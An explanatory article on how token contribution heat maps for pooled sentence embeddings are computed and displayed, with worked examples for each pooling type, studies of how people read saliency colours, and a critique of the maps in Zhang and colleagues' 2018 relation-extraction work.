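# Heat maps of token contributions to pooled sentence representations: how they are made and what they show about a model's reasoning

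## What is a token contribution map of a pooled representation?

A token contribution map colours each word of a text by how much it contributed to the single vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network uses to represent the text. Darker words contributed more. Many networks that classify sentences, extract facts from them or search through them compute a vector for every word, then combine these into one vector for the whole text. This step is called pooling, and its result is the pooled representation, or sentence embedding. Researchers use the maps to argue about what a network takes from a sentence, such as whether it follows the grammar or whether small words like "the" contribute anything.

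### One sentence and its grammar

An example is the sentence "He was not a relative of Mike Cane". It is the end of a longer sentence that Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018) used in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction* to illustrate a problem in relation extraction. Relation extraction is the task of deciding whether a sentence states a relation between two entities and, if so, which relation from a fixed list. The entities here are "he" and "Mike Cane", and the correct answer is "no relation" because the speaker denies the family tie.

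A dependency tree represents the grammar of a sentence as links between single words. Every word except the top one is attached to the word it depends on grammatically. In the example, "relative" is at the top. "He", "was", "not", "a" and "Mike Cane" are attached directly to it, and "of" is attached to "Mike Cane". The dependency path between two words is the shortest chain of links that joins them. The path between the two entities runs from "he" to "relative" to "Mike Cane", which gives most of the information needed to name the relation but leaves out "not". A system that used only this path would classify the two men as relatives, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose the sentence.

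"Was", "not", "a" and "of" are function words, which are grammatical words such as determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries and negations, as opposed to content words like "relative". Function words are short and frequent, but some affect a sentence's meaning much more than others. Deleting "a" leaves the meaning of the sentence intact, while deleting "not" reverses it.

### From tokens to a pooled representation

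A network first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a stored vector, which an encoder then updates using the surrounding text. The method depends on the architecture. A recurrent network processes the sentence word by word and carries a running state along. The bidirectional LSTM, a standard choice in 2017, makes one pass from each end and joins the two states at every word. A graph convolutional network, the type that Zhang and colleagues built, passes information along the links of the dependency tree. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a Transformer with 12 or 24 layers, in which each position draws directly on the others. All of these encoders output one vector per token, which usually carries information from other positions as well as its own.

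Each token has its own vector, so a longer sentence has more vectors. The layers that come next require an input of fixed size. Pooling combines the token vectors into a pooled representation, which has the same number of dimensions (places in the list of numbers) regardless of the text's length. It may have a few hundred dimensions or a few thousand.

The last part of the system is the readout, which turns the pooled representation into a usable output. For relation extraction, the readout is a classifier that assigns a probability to every relation on the list and to "no relation". For search, it is a comparison between two pooled representations, most often their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way. The same encoder can be used with both kinds of readout. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) trained a BERT-style sentence encoder with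 a classifier on top, then removed the classifier and compared sentences by cosine similarity.

### Four kinds of pooling

For each dimension, max pooling keeps the largest value that any token vector has there. One number in the pooled representation may therefore come from "relative", the next from "not" and the one after from "Cane". *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) explains the use of max pooling by the hope that each dimension will specialise in one sort of evidence and the maximum will pick out the strongest instance. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, gave a more practical reason. Their network had to label the role that a given word plays towards a given verb. Most other words in a sentence have no bearing on that role, so they thought it made little sense to average over all of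 them. Max pooling was common in the convolutional networks of those years, which compute each token vector from a small window of neighbouring words. Zhang and colleagues used it on their graph encoder, and Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, used it on the recurrent encoder InferSent.

Mean pooling averages all token vectors, so every position has the same weight. It is the default in Sentence-BERT, where Reimers and Gurevych also tried max pooling.

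Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the token vectors. A small trained component computes a weight for each position from these vectors, and the weights add up to one. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, put such a component on a bidirectional LSTM. It produces several sets of weights for each sentence because, they argue, a long sentence has several parts to its meaning and a single average would tend to capture only one. The sentence embedding is therefore a stack of vectors, one for each set of weights.

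Last-token pooling keeps the vector at one position and drops the rest. In the plain recurrent encoders that Conneau and colleagues included in their comparison, this is the position of the last word, where the encoder has processed the whole sentence. BERT-style encoders often use the first position instead, where BERT inserts a special marker that stands for no word. The marker's vector can serve as a summary of the text, so the operation is the same even though the name "last-token" fits badly. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still cites the mean and this marker as its examples of how Transformer embedding models produce one vector. Embedding models built on generative language models commonly use the vector at the end of the text, because these language models read only from left to right and no earlier position has access to the whole text.

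*Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (Chen, Ling and Zhu, 2018) treats the first three of these operations as special cases of one scheme, in which every token has a separate weight in every dimension. Under max pooling, a single token has all the weight in a given dimension. Under mean pooling, all tokens have equal weights, and under ordinary attention pooling, a token has the same weight in every dimension. Last-token pooling can be included by giving the last token all the weight in every dimension. In this scheme, pooling always divides a fixed amount of weight among the positions, and a contribution map shows this division.

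### What the colours stand for

Zhang and colleagues published maps of three sentences, each showing the part of the dependency tree that the network processed. One sentence reports the death of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the relation to extract is the city of death. A word's shade depends on how many dimensions its position supplied to the pooled representation during max pooling. The researchers left out punctuation. Other maps omit the tree and place a coloured background behind running text, so a reader can take in a whole restaurant review at a glance.

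The colour shows a position's contribution share, which is the fraction of the pooled representation that a stated rule credits to that position. For max pooling, the rule can be to count the dimensions in which the position supplies the maximum, and for attention pooling it can be to read off the weights. Two such rules may colour the same sentence differently. The credit also goes to a position in a late layer of the network, whose vector includes some of the context. Shen, He and colleagues (2014) noted a similar problem with their own display in *A Latent Semantic Model with Convolutional-Pooling Structure for Information Retrieval*, where each feature came from a word and its neighbours but only the centre word appeared in bold.

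### Vector, prediction, similarity

People often say that a word "contributed" or "was important" without saying to what. It could be at least three things, and each needs a different map.

A token contribution map can show how much each token contributed to the pooled vector itself. These contributions depend on the encoder and the pooling step, not on the readout, so replacing the classifier would not change the map. Zhang and colleagues' shaded sentences are maps of this kind.

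A map of the prediction shows how much each token contributed to the classifier's answer, "no relation". These contributions depend on how the classifier weights the pooled vector, and it may put heavy weight on a few dimensions and almost none on the others. Suppose, as the architecture allows, that "relative" supplied a hundred dimensions that the classifier disregards, while "not" supplied five that decide the answer. A map of the pooled vector would show "relative" dark and "not" pale, and a map of the prediction would show the reverse. The classifier may also have other inputs. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, it receives the pooled vector of the sentence and two more vectors, made by pooling over the words of each entity separately, which a map of the sentence vector leaves out.

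A similarity involves two texts, so a map drawn from one sentence alone cannot explain it. The example has the same pooled vector whether it is compared with "Mike Cane has no living family" or "He was not at home", but "relative" probably accounts for much of the match with the first, while other words must account for any match with the second. Shen and colleagues, who worked on web search, made an early attempt to trace a match to words in both texts. They took a query and the title of a matching page, looked for dimensions with high values in both, and traced each dimension back to the words that had supplied the maximum. In one pair, "auto" and "calculator" in the query were linked to "car" and "estimates" in the title. This trace does not quite explain the similarity itself, because their network has one more layer between max pooling and the cosine.

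### Where the display comes from

Researchers showed which positions max pooling drew on before the heat maps appeared. In 2011, Collobert and colleagues charted how many of 300 features the max layer took from each word's position in a sentence. In 2014, Shen and colleagues bolded the words behind the five highest values in the pooled vector.

The heat map proper came from computer vision, where researchers had traced the decisions of image classifiers back to regions of the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2016) applied the technique to sentences such as "I hate the movie". They calculated how strongly a class score responds to a tiny change in each number of each word's input vector. This is a first derivative, so they called the result first-derivative saliency. They displayed it as a grid, with a row for every word and a cell for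 every dimension. The method is a form of input attribution, which credits an output to the input words without examining the pooling step. The paper's abstract describes salience as the amount that a unit contributes to the composed meaning of the sentence, which would fit a map of the sentence vector, but for the sentiment classifiers the map shows how the words affect the class score.

In 2017, Lin and colleagues applied heat maps to the sentence embedding itself. Attention pooling already produces the weights, so they could colour the text without any further calculation. They proposed one heat map for each row of the embedding and another that sums the weights over all rows to give a general view. Their examples include one-star and five-star Yelp reviews. In the same year, Conneau and colleagues counted how often max pooling selected each position, and printed the counts for an untrained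 network next to those for a trained one so that readers could compare them. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues combined such counts with dependency trees.

The descriptions published with these maps claim more than the maps show. Lin and colleagues wrote that the summed map reveals which words the embedding takes into account and which it skips. Conneau and colleagues wrote that their model learns to focus on the words carrying most of the meaning, and Zhang and colleagues that theirs often focuses on the dependency path and learns to ignore determiners. These verbs describe how a model treats language, but a count of dimensions or a set of attention weights measures only one step in the middle of a calculation. The encoder before that step has already moved information between the words, and the readout after it may use only part of what it receives. This leaves open what one can infer about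 the model from a word shaded dark on the map.

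## How is each token's share computed and displayed?

A shade on a contribution map stands for a number, and researchers calculate that number differently for each kind of pooling. The rules are simple enough to work through by hand. One of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues mapped mentions "the founder of the Galleon Group". Suppose that a text consisted of only three words from it, and that the encoder produced these token vectors:

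- the = (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9)
- founder = (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1)
- Galleon = (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4)

These are invented values, and a real network would have hundreds of dimensions instead of four.

### Max pooling

Max pooling gives the example a pooled vector of (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9). "Founder" supplies the first three values and "the" supplies the last. The counting rule therefore gives "founder" 75%, "the" 25% and "Galleon" 0%. *Discriminative Neural Sentence Modeling by Tree-Based Convolution* (2015), which describes a sentiment classifier that works on parse trees, used this rule three years before Zhang and colleagues. Its map colours each word and prints the fraction next to it.

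The count doesn't reflect how close the other tokens come to the largest value. "Galleon" has the second-largest value in all four dimensions and is only 0.1 below the largest in two of them, but its count is zero. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the largest value, so the 0.9 from "the" counts the same as the 0.6 from "founder".

A token whose values are all large will have the highest value in many dimensions, whatever information it carries. Zhang and colleagues saw this risk in their network, where each layer adds up the vectors of a word's grammatical neighbours. A word with many links could end up with a much larger vector than a word with one and dominate the sentence representation, so they divided each sum by the number of links. Without that step, their maps might have mostly shown which words have many links.

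Ties between tokens need a separate rule. Two tokens rarely have the same value in a dimension unless the encoder ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The tree-based classifier of 2015 uses a ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues give it as an example of the function in their graph layers. After a ReLU, all tokens may have zero in the same dimension. The maximum is then zero and no token has supplied anything, but a program that looks up the position of the maximum still returns a token's position. NumPy, a standard numerical library, returns the first.

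Suppose the three vectors had a fifth, empty dimension, in which every token has zero. If ties go to the first token, "The" would win that dimension too, and its share would rise from 25% to 40%. Splitting the credit equally would give "Galleon" 6.7%, even though it supplies nothing. Leaving empty dimensions out of the count would keep the shares at 25%, 75% and 0%. Of these three treatments, only the last gives no word credit for an empty dimension. Zhang and colleagues do not mention ties in the caption to their maps. If a network has many empty dimensions, the choice of treatment could visibly change the map, most of all at the first word of the text.

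### Mean pooling

Mean pooling gives each of n tokens the same weight, 1/n, so a map of the weights would be a uniform grey. To have any contrast, the map has to show how far each token vector moved the average in the average's final direction. This is a projection, and it uses the dot product of two vectors, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results.

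Call the token vector x and the pooled vector p. The rule is:

share = (x · p) / (n × |p|²)

Here |p| is the length of the pooled vector p, so |p|² is the sum of its squared values. The formula follows from the definition of the mean, by which p is the sum of all token vectors divided by n. Taking the dot product of both sides with p gives |p|² on one side and one term for each token on the other. Dividing by |p|² turns these terms into shares that add up to one.

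In the example, p is about (0.5, 0.467, 0.467, 0.467) and |p|² is 0.903. The dot product of "the" with p is 0.707. Dividing this by 3 × 0.903 gives "the" a share of 26.1%. "Founder" gets 38.9% and "Galleon" 35.1%.

Shares can also be computed for units other than tokens. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) breaks the token vectors of mean-pooled embedding models into "atoms", which are recurring directions that a learning algorithm extracts from many token vectors. Each atom's score is its average activation times its dot product with the pooled vector, and the scores are normalised to sum to one. The paper points out that an atom that is moderately active at every token can have the same average as one with a single large spike. A map with a share for every position would show the difference.

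A projection share can be negative. If the vector for "the" were (−0.2, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1) and the other two words kept theirs, the shares would be −14.2% for "the", 61.9% for "founder" and 52.3% for "Galleon". The negative sign means that "the" pointed away from the average and made the pooled vector shorter. It does not indicate negative sentiment or evidence against a particular prediction.

The projection is also less informative when a network's token vectors all share a large common component. *Towards Improved Sentence Representations Using Token Graphs* (Mantri, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that many token vectors in large language models point in similar directions, even for unrelated words. For example, adding 2 to every number in the original three vectors changes the shares to 32.0%, 34.4% and 33.7%, close to an even split, although the differences between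 the tokens stay the same. The max-pooling counts do not change. A nearly uniform map of a mean-pooled model may therefore reflect a common offset, so it does not show that the model treats all words alike.

### Attention pooling

The weights in attention pooling come from a score for each token. Mantri and colleagues calculate it with a common formula in the last step of their pooling method:

score = v · tanh(Wx + b)

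W is a trained matrix, b and v are trained vectors, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all tokens, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 for "the", "founder" and "Galleon" become weights of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

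The simplest map colours each word by its weight. The weight multiplies the token's vector, so what the token adds to the pooled vector also depends on that vector's length. The vectors for "the", "founder" and "Galleon" have lengths of 0.97, 1.22 and 1.01. Multiplying each length by the token's weight and dividing by the total gives shares of 46.1%, 34.8% and 19.1%. The share for "founder" is almost five percentage points higher than its weight because its vector is the longest.

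*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed how far the two measures can diverge in BERT's attention steps, where each position collects information from the others. Its results therefore concern context mixing, not the final pooling. Both compute a weighted sum of vectors, but in attention each vector first goes through a trained transformation, and the relevant length is the one after that transformation.

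One study ran 992 Wikipedia passages through a BERT model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads (parallel attention steps with separate weights). Within a head, the lengths of the token vectors that the weights multiply typically varied by about 22% around their average. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could add about 13 times as much as another with the same weight.

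Kobayashi and colleagues found that the two kinds of map differ systematically. BERT's heads often give large weights to punctuation and to the separator, a marker that BERT places after each passage, but the transformed vectors at these positions tend to be short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary words. A map of the weights would therefore show the separator as one of the darkest positions even though it adds little to the sum. This supports an earlier suggestion that attending to the separator lets a head collect almost nothing.

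Common words also tended to have shorter transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. The two maps would therefore show words like "the" differently, so the choice of measure matters for any claim about function words. Kobayashi and colleagues also used both measures to pair each source word with its translation in a German-to-English translation system. Weight times length came closer to the reference pairings than weight alone.

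Weight times length still does not account for direction. In the example, the three weighted lengths add up to 1.06, but the pooled vector has a length of only 0.91 because the token vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out. The projection accounts for this. For attention pooling, replacing 1/n in the formula with the token's weight gives shares of 45.4%, 33.4% and 21.2%.

### Last-token pooling

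Under last-token pooling, the chosen position gets a 100% share and all others get 0%. In the example, "Galleon" gets the full share. This correctly describes the pooling step, but the resulting map is useless. Many models also place a marker at the chosen position, and for those models a map that leaves out markers would be blank.

To map such a model, researchers have to look at a step before pooling. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to sort medical articles by type of study, with a classifier that reads the vector of a single marker. They coloured the words of an abstract by the attention weights from the encoder's last layer, averaged over all heads. Their map shows how information moved between positions before pooling, and has the limits of any map of weights alone.

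### Why the rankings differ

The table lists each token's share in the example under each rule. For max pooling, it also includes the projection, which is the sum of the squared values a token supplied, divided by the squared length of the pooled vector.

| Pooling and rule | the | founder | Galleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, count of dimensions | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Max, projection | 35.2% | 64.8% | 0% |
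| Mean, weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Mean, projection | 26.1% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| Attention, weight | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Attention, weight times length | 46.1% | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| Attention, projection | 45.4% | 33.4% | 21.2% |
| Last-token | 0% | 0% | 100% |

"The" ranks second under max pooling, last under the mean projection and first under attention. Its vector has one very high value and three low ones. Max pooling keeps only the highest value in each dimension, so that one value is enough to place "the" above "Galleon", whose middling values are never the highest. The mean includes every value, so "Galleon" benefits from its middling ones. "The" ranks last there because its high value is in a dimension where the other two words are weak, which makes its vector point away from the average.

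Under attention, the trained component mostly determines the outcome. It gave "the" the largest weight. To rank above "the", "founder" would need a vector more than 1.67 times as long, but its vector is only 1.26 times as long.

The shares in the table differ partly because of the pooling operation and partly because of the rule. The projection applies to every kind of pooling, so comparing only the projection rows isolates the effect of the operation. In those rows, "the" gets 35.2% under max pooling, 26.1% under the mean and 45.4% under attention. Changing only the rule can also make a large difference. Under max pooling, the share of "the" is ten percentage points higher with the projection than with the count. A published map is hard to interpret unless its caption gives both the pooling operation and the rule. These shares describe only the pooled vector, and a readout can change the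 order again.

### From shares to colours

Networks often split words into pieces, while maps usually colour whole words. Suppose the network had received "Galleon" as "Gall" and "eon", with shares of 20% and 15%. Adding them gives the word 35%, and averaging them gives 17.5%. Adding keeps the total at 100%, but it favours words with many pieces. If every piece had an equal share, a three-piece word would get three times the share of "the". Rare words and names tend to have more pieces than function words, so adding tends to make content words darker. Averaging removes this advantage, but the shares no longer add up to 100%. Tehenan and colleagues combined the pieces of each word into one token vector before their analysis. This avoids the problem in the display, but the average over merged words generally differs from the average over pieces that the model computes.

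Most maps leave out markers, and some leave out punctuation, as Zhang and colleagues did. This makes a map easier to read, but the omitted positions may hold much of the total, especially in maps of attention weights. Suppose markers and punctuation together had 60% of the total and "founder" had 10%. Rescaling the remaining shares to 100% would raise "founder" to 25%. Readers can judge this figure only if the caption includes the omitted share.

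The researcher must also decide which value gets the darkest colour. If the scale adapts to each sentence, the top word is always fully dark and looks equally decisive whether its share is barely the largest or nearly the total. Using one scale for the whole collection makes sentences comparable. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) did this for a fact-checking model in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They divided all scores by 0.405, the largest score they observed in their data, to use the full colour range. A score of 0.1 then had about a quarter of the full intensity in every sentence, even where it was the highest score.

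Shares shrink as sentences get longer. An even split gives each word 20% in a five-word sentence but only 5% in a twenty-word one, so a 10% share is below average in the first and above average in the second. If all sentences use the same color scale, long ones look pale throughout. Multiplying each share by the number of words in its sentence fixes this, because a value above one then always means more than an even split.

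An even split is not always the right baseline. Conneau and colleagues found that the maxima in their untrained network were spread fairly evenly, but with consistently more at the first and last positions. If the first word is dark in the trained network's heat map, some of that colour may therefore come from the architecture rather than from learning.

People expect darker colours to represent larger amounts. In an experiment in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026), participants correctly interpreted colour maps faster when the legend matched this expectation, and when it placed larger values higher up. Word maps on a white page nearly always use darker shades for larger shares. Negative shares need a second colour, because a scale from white to red would leave them white, the same as words that contribute nothing.

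Finally, the researcher chooses which sentences to show. Zhang and colleagues show three sentences, all of which their network classified correctly, so readers cannot tell whether the maps look different when the network is wrong. The tree-based convolution paper had space for only one sentence, but says in a footnote that the example "was not chosen deliberately", and more maps are on a website. This guards better against a flattering selection. However, the map came from a version of the network that pools all words together, while the main accuracy results came from a version that pools two groups of words separately.

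### What people read into the colours

Researchers have tested whether people correctly read the number that a word's colour encodes. Most of these experiments used maps of token contributions to a prediction rather than to a pooled vector, but both kinds of map show running text with coloured words.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English online reviews and told them that the red shading marked how important each word was to a model that judges sentiment. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were actually random and differed for every participant. Any word could appear in any shade, so the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. They fitted a statistical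 model to 7,442 ratings, estimating a curve for each factor and allowing for the habits of individual raters.

The shade had by far the strongest effect, so participants did broadly understand the display. But several other factors that should have had no effect also changed the ratings:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to a length of about eight characters, after which the ratings fell again.
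- Words in long sentences received lower ratings than words of the same shade in short sentences.
- A word's rating depended on its rank among the shades in its sentence, and not only on its own shade.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

Schuff and colleagues attribute the effect of word length to the coloured area, since they used a fixed-width font and a word with twice as many letters had twice as much colour. They have no firm explanation for the decline after eight characters. The effect of sentiment suggests that participants let their own opinions influence their ratings. One participant wrote that they could not see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, although the model had supposedly coded it as red. Other comments show that some participants treated very pale words as uncoloured,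 which matters for long sentences, where most shares are small.

The area effect matters for function words because they are usually short. In the mean-pooled example, "the" has 26% of the total share. If the shade is proportional to the share, "the" gets only about 13% of the colour on the page, because it has three letters while "founder" and "Galleon" have seven each. A reader who responds to the amount of colour will underestimate the contribution of determiners even when the map is accurate.

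Two further experiments tested whether the effects held under other conditions. In the first, 25 German speakers rated 150 German sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and order of presentation affected ratings again, but rank did not. Capitalisation and a word's grammatical role also had significant effects, which they had not had in English. Words for times and numbers received especially high ratings, perhaps because participants thought them important for checking facts. The second experiment used English sentences with scores from a real sentiment model, and found significant effects of word length, rank and word frequency. Word length was the only one of these distortions to appear in all three experiments.

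Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of one word affects how people read the next. For example, a dark "New" in "New York" might make "York" seem more important than its own shade indicates. They showed 150 sentences from Wikipedia to 100 crowdworkers. Of these, 64 saw random shades and 36 saw scores calculated with SHAP, an input attribution method. Participants again rated one word per sentence.

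Neighbouring words did affect the ratings. With random shades, the rating of a medium-intensity word moved towards the shade of its left neighbour if the two formed a set phrase, so a dark "New" raised the rating of "York". If the left neighbour was unrelated, a dark shade on it made the word seem less important. With the SHAP scores, the right neighbour within a phrase affected the rating instead, and the direction of the effect depended on how dark the rated word was. A designer would struggle to correct for this, because the effect changes with the scores displayed.

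Neighbouring words also had a much weaker influence than the colour itself. In the statistical model for the random shades, the test statistic was 581 for the shade of the rated word, 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for any of the neighbour terms. Jacovi and colleagues describe their result as a proof of existence, showing that a word's surroundings can change how people read its colour in a common setting. They also confirmed the effect of word length, but found no effect of sentence length or rank with random shades, so these two distortions are less certain than the first.

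### Bars, corrected colours and descriptions

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies, corrected colours and bars, in their experiment with real scores. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars, and together they gave 9,000 ratings. To correct the colours, the researchers used the statistical model from the first study to predict how people would misjudge each word, then made words they expected to be overrated paler and those they expected to be underrated darker. The bars replaced colour entirely, with one bar for each word in a separate area. All bars had the same width regardless of word length, and the top and bottom of the area gave readers fixed reference points.

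The bars removed the effect of word length, as intended. The corrected colours removed the drift over the course of the experiment, but replaced the original word-length effect with a different one that was just as strong. Neither remedy helped with most of the other distortions. For example, people who saw bars still judged words relative to others in the sentence, even though the bars had a visible zero and maximum.

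In a study by Carvallo and colleagues, medical experts found bars less helpful and more frustrating than coloured backgrounds. Five experts each sorted 200 research articles with help from a model that highlighted words in the abstracts. The words appeared with a coloured background, in lighter or darker print, with bars underneath, or without any highlighting. After each article, the experts rated the highlighted words for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Bars scored lowest for every type of article, averaging 1.75 for systematic reviews, compared with 2.58 for coloured backgrounds. Average frustration was 49 out of 100 with bars and 30 with coloured backgrounds.

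These findings do not contradict those of Schuff and colleagues, who measured how far ratings departed from the displayed values and did not ask which display people liked. Bars may well be more accurate but less pleasant to use. Five experts are also too few to settle the matter, even with 1,000 ratings. The low scores for every display are more informative. The experts gave the highlighted words no more than about 3 out of 5, while they gave the model's stated probability more than 4. They were least frustrated, and thought they performed best, when they saw no highlighting, though this may be because only the plain page was already familiar to them.

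Some researchers have changed the unit of the display instead. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a user study in which its software coloured either whole sentences or a mixture of longer and shorter spans. Participants had no significant preference, but this does not show which display they read more accurately. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) recruited a much larger group, 800 crowd workers, but to compare seven methods of calculating the scores. They found notable differences between text and images, so lessons from image heat maps may not apply to words.

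Another remedy is to replace the colours with a description. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with texts that describe which words were important. Some texts were written by the language model GPT-3.5 and others were generated from fixed templates. People rated the GPT-3.5 texts highest by a wide margin, but these texts did not reproduce the numbers faithfully and included common-sense reasoning that was not in the heat maps. The template texts were faithful by design but less helpful. A simpler option is to print the share next to each coloured word, as the tree-based convolution paper did in 2015. Neither Schuff and colleagues nor Carvallo and colleagues included that option in their comparisons.

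## What did the maps show about syntactic paths in relation extraction?

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues made the two best-known claims drawn from token contribution maps, one about the dependency path and one about determiners. Both claims rest mainly on a few shaded sentences. Experiments give better evidence about the path than the maps do. The same researchers rebuilt the network without some of its parts and measured how much accuracy it lost, and others have since tested what relation extraction systems need to reach their answers.

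### The network behind the maps

Zhang and colleagues' contextualized graph convolutional network (C-GCN) begins with a bidirectional LSTM over the whole sentence. A pruning step cuts the dependency tree down to the words near the path between the two entities. Graph layers then pass information along the remaining links, max pooling combines the resulting vectors, and a classifier chooses the relation. The team also tested a plain GCN, which has no LSTM and starts from stored word vectors.

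Each graph layer computes a new vector for word i from the old vectors h of the word and its neighbours in the tree:

new h(i) = σ( Σ W h(j) / d(i) + b )

The sum runs over every word j linked to i, and over i itself. W is a trained matrix, b is a trained vector, σ is the ReLU function, and d(i) is the number of words in the sum. Including word i in its own sum is called a self-loop. No word in a dependency tree links to itself, so without self-loops a word's new vector would contain nothing from its old one. Dividing by d(i) prevents words with many links from getting larger vectors.

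In "He was not a relative of Mike Cane", with the name taken as one unit, "relative" has five links. Its sum therefore has six terms, one for each linked word and one for "relative" itself, each with a weight of one sixth. "Not" is linked only to "relative", so the two words have equal weight in the new vector for "not". The version used in the main experiments had two graph layers, so each word's vector could include information from words up to two links away.

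The layers treat links as two-way and ignore their grammatical labels. Zhang and colleagues tried separate matrices for the two directions, which did not help, and gates that depended on the label, which lowered the scores. They suggest that the words already contain enough information. For example, "A's son, B" and "B's son, A" differ in which name has the "'s" attached, so a network can tell them apart without information about the links' direction.

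The pruning step has one setting, K, the greatest distance from the path at which a word may stay. Pruning starts from the subtree rooted at the two entities' lowest common ancestor. With K = 0 only the path remains. With K = 1 every word attached directly to the path stays too, and with K = ∞ the whole subtree stays. In the Mike Cane sentence, K = 0 deletes "not" and K = 1 keeps it. Another example from the paper is "She was diagnosed with cancer last year, and succumbed this June". The path runs from "she" to "diagnosed" to "cancer", which doesn't establish that cancer caused her death. K = 1 adds "succumbed".

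The classifier concatenates the max-pooled vectors of the sentence, the subject and the object, passes the result through feed-forward layers, and outputs a probability for each relation.

### Scores on TACRED

Zhang and colleagues mainly used TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 entity pairs in sentences. Each pair has one of 41 relations, such as employer or city of death, or the label "no relation". They replaced the two entities with markers that give only their role and type, such as "subject, person". This keeps a network from memorising which names go with which relations.

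The usual score on TACRED is F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted relations that are correct) with recall (the share of relations in the data that the system finds). The C-GCN scored 66.4 on the test set and the plain GCN 64.0. An earlier LSTM with the same group's attention method, but no dependency tree, scored 65.1. An LSTM that processed only the words on the dependency path scored 58.7.

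The tree gave a small improvement over a good model of word order. The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. The researchers trained each model five times and compared them on the development set, which is data set aside for tuning. On 847 examples (3.7%), the C-GCN was right in at least three more of the five runs than the LSTM, and the reverse was true for 629 (2.8%). Models with a tree did better when the entities were far apart in the sentence. Averaging the two models' probabilities, with a weight of 0.6 on the C-GCN, raised the score to 68.2.

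The researchers also varied K for the GCN, the C-GCN and an older tree-based LSTM. All three were most accurate at K = 1 and less accurate with either the path alone or the full tree.

### Three shaded sentences

Zhang and colleagues drew their three maps to see what the C-GCN was doing. The maps cover the sentence about Mandelbrot's death, one about the physicist Ginzburg, who worked at the Lebedev Physics Institute, and one that names Raj Rajaratnam as the founder of the Galleon Group. Each map shows only the pruned tree, without punctuation, and its shading represents the max-pooling counts. The network classified all three sentences correctly, as it did the sentences in three other maps they published.

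Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model often focuses on the dependency path, sometimes uses words off the path to reinforce its prediction, and learns to ignore determiners because they rarely affect the relation.

The pruning rule accounts for part of the first conclusion. In a correct parse of the Mandelbrot sentence, the clause about his theory of roughness and its applications is at least two links from the path. The rule removes that clause, 18 of the sentence's 29 words, before pooling starts, so those words could not have been dark on the map however the model was trained. The map can only show how contributions are divided between the path and the words attached to it.

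A dark path has to be compared with a baseline. The fragment about Mike Cane has seven units after pruning with K = 1, and three are on the path, so an even split would already give the path 43% of the dimensions. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their results with an even split, or report the average share for path words over the development set, which has more than 22,000 examples. Three sentences are too few to show whether the path usually receives 50% or 90%.

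Unlike Conneau and colleagues, they did not draw the same maps for an untrained network either. That comparison matters most for the verb "learns". If determiners were just as pale before training, their vectors would be weak for some other reason, such as the stored word vectors the network starts from. The maps show that determiners are pale in the trained network, but not whether training made them pale.

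The map also covers only one of the three vectors that the classifier receives. The other two, the subject and object vectors, come from the entities at the two ends of the path, so the map probably understates how much the classifier receives from the path. Zhang and colleagues found that a network without either these two vectors or the feed-forward layers lost only 1.0 points of F1. The sentence vector can therefore support most of the performance by itself, though the complete network may still use the entity vectors heavily.

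### The ranking of grammatical links

Zhang and colleagues also scored the links in the dependency trees across the development set. Each link's score was the number of pooled dimensions whose values came from the word at either end. They then listed the three highest-scoring links for each relation. Most contain a noun or verb that indicates the relation. For a person's children, the top links connect "son" to the subject, "son" to the object, and "survived" to the subject. For schools attended, they connect "graduated", "earned" and "attended" to the subject.

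The table is better evidence than three hand-picked sentences because it covers the whole development set. It supports the view that the words with the largest shares tend to be informative. It is weaker evidence about the syntactic path, because it does not separate links on the path from the others. For example, the link from "largest" to "shareholder", which is among the top three for shareholders, may well be off the path.

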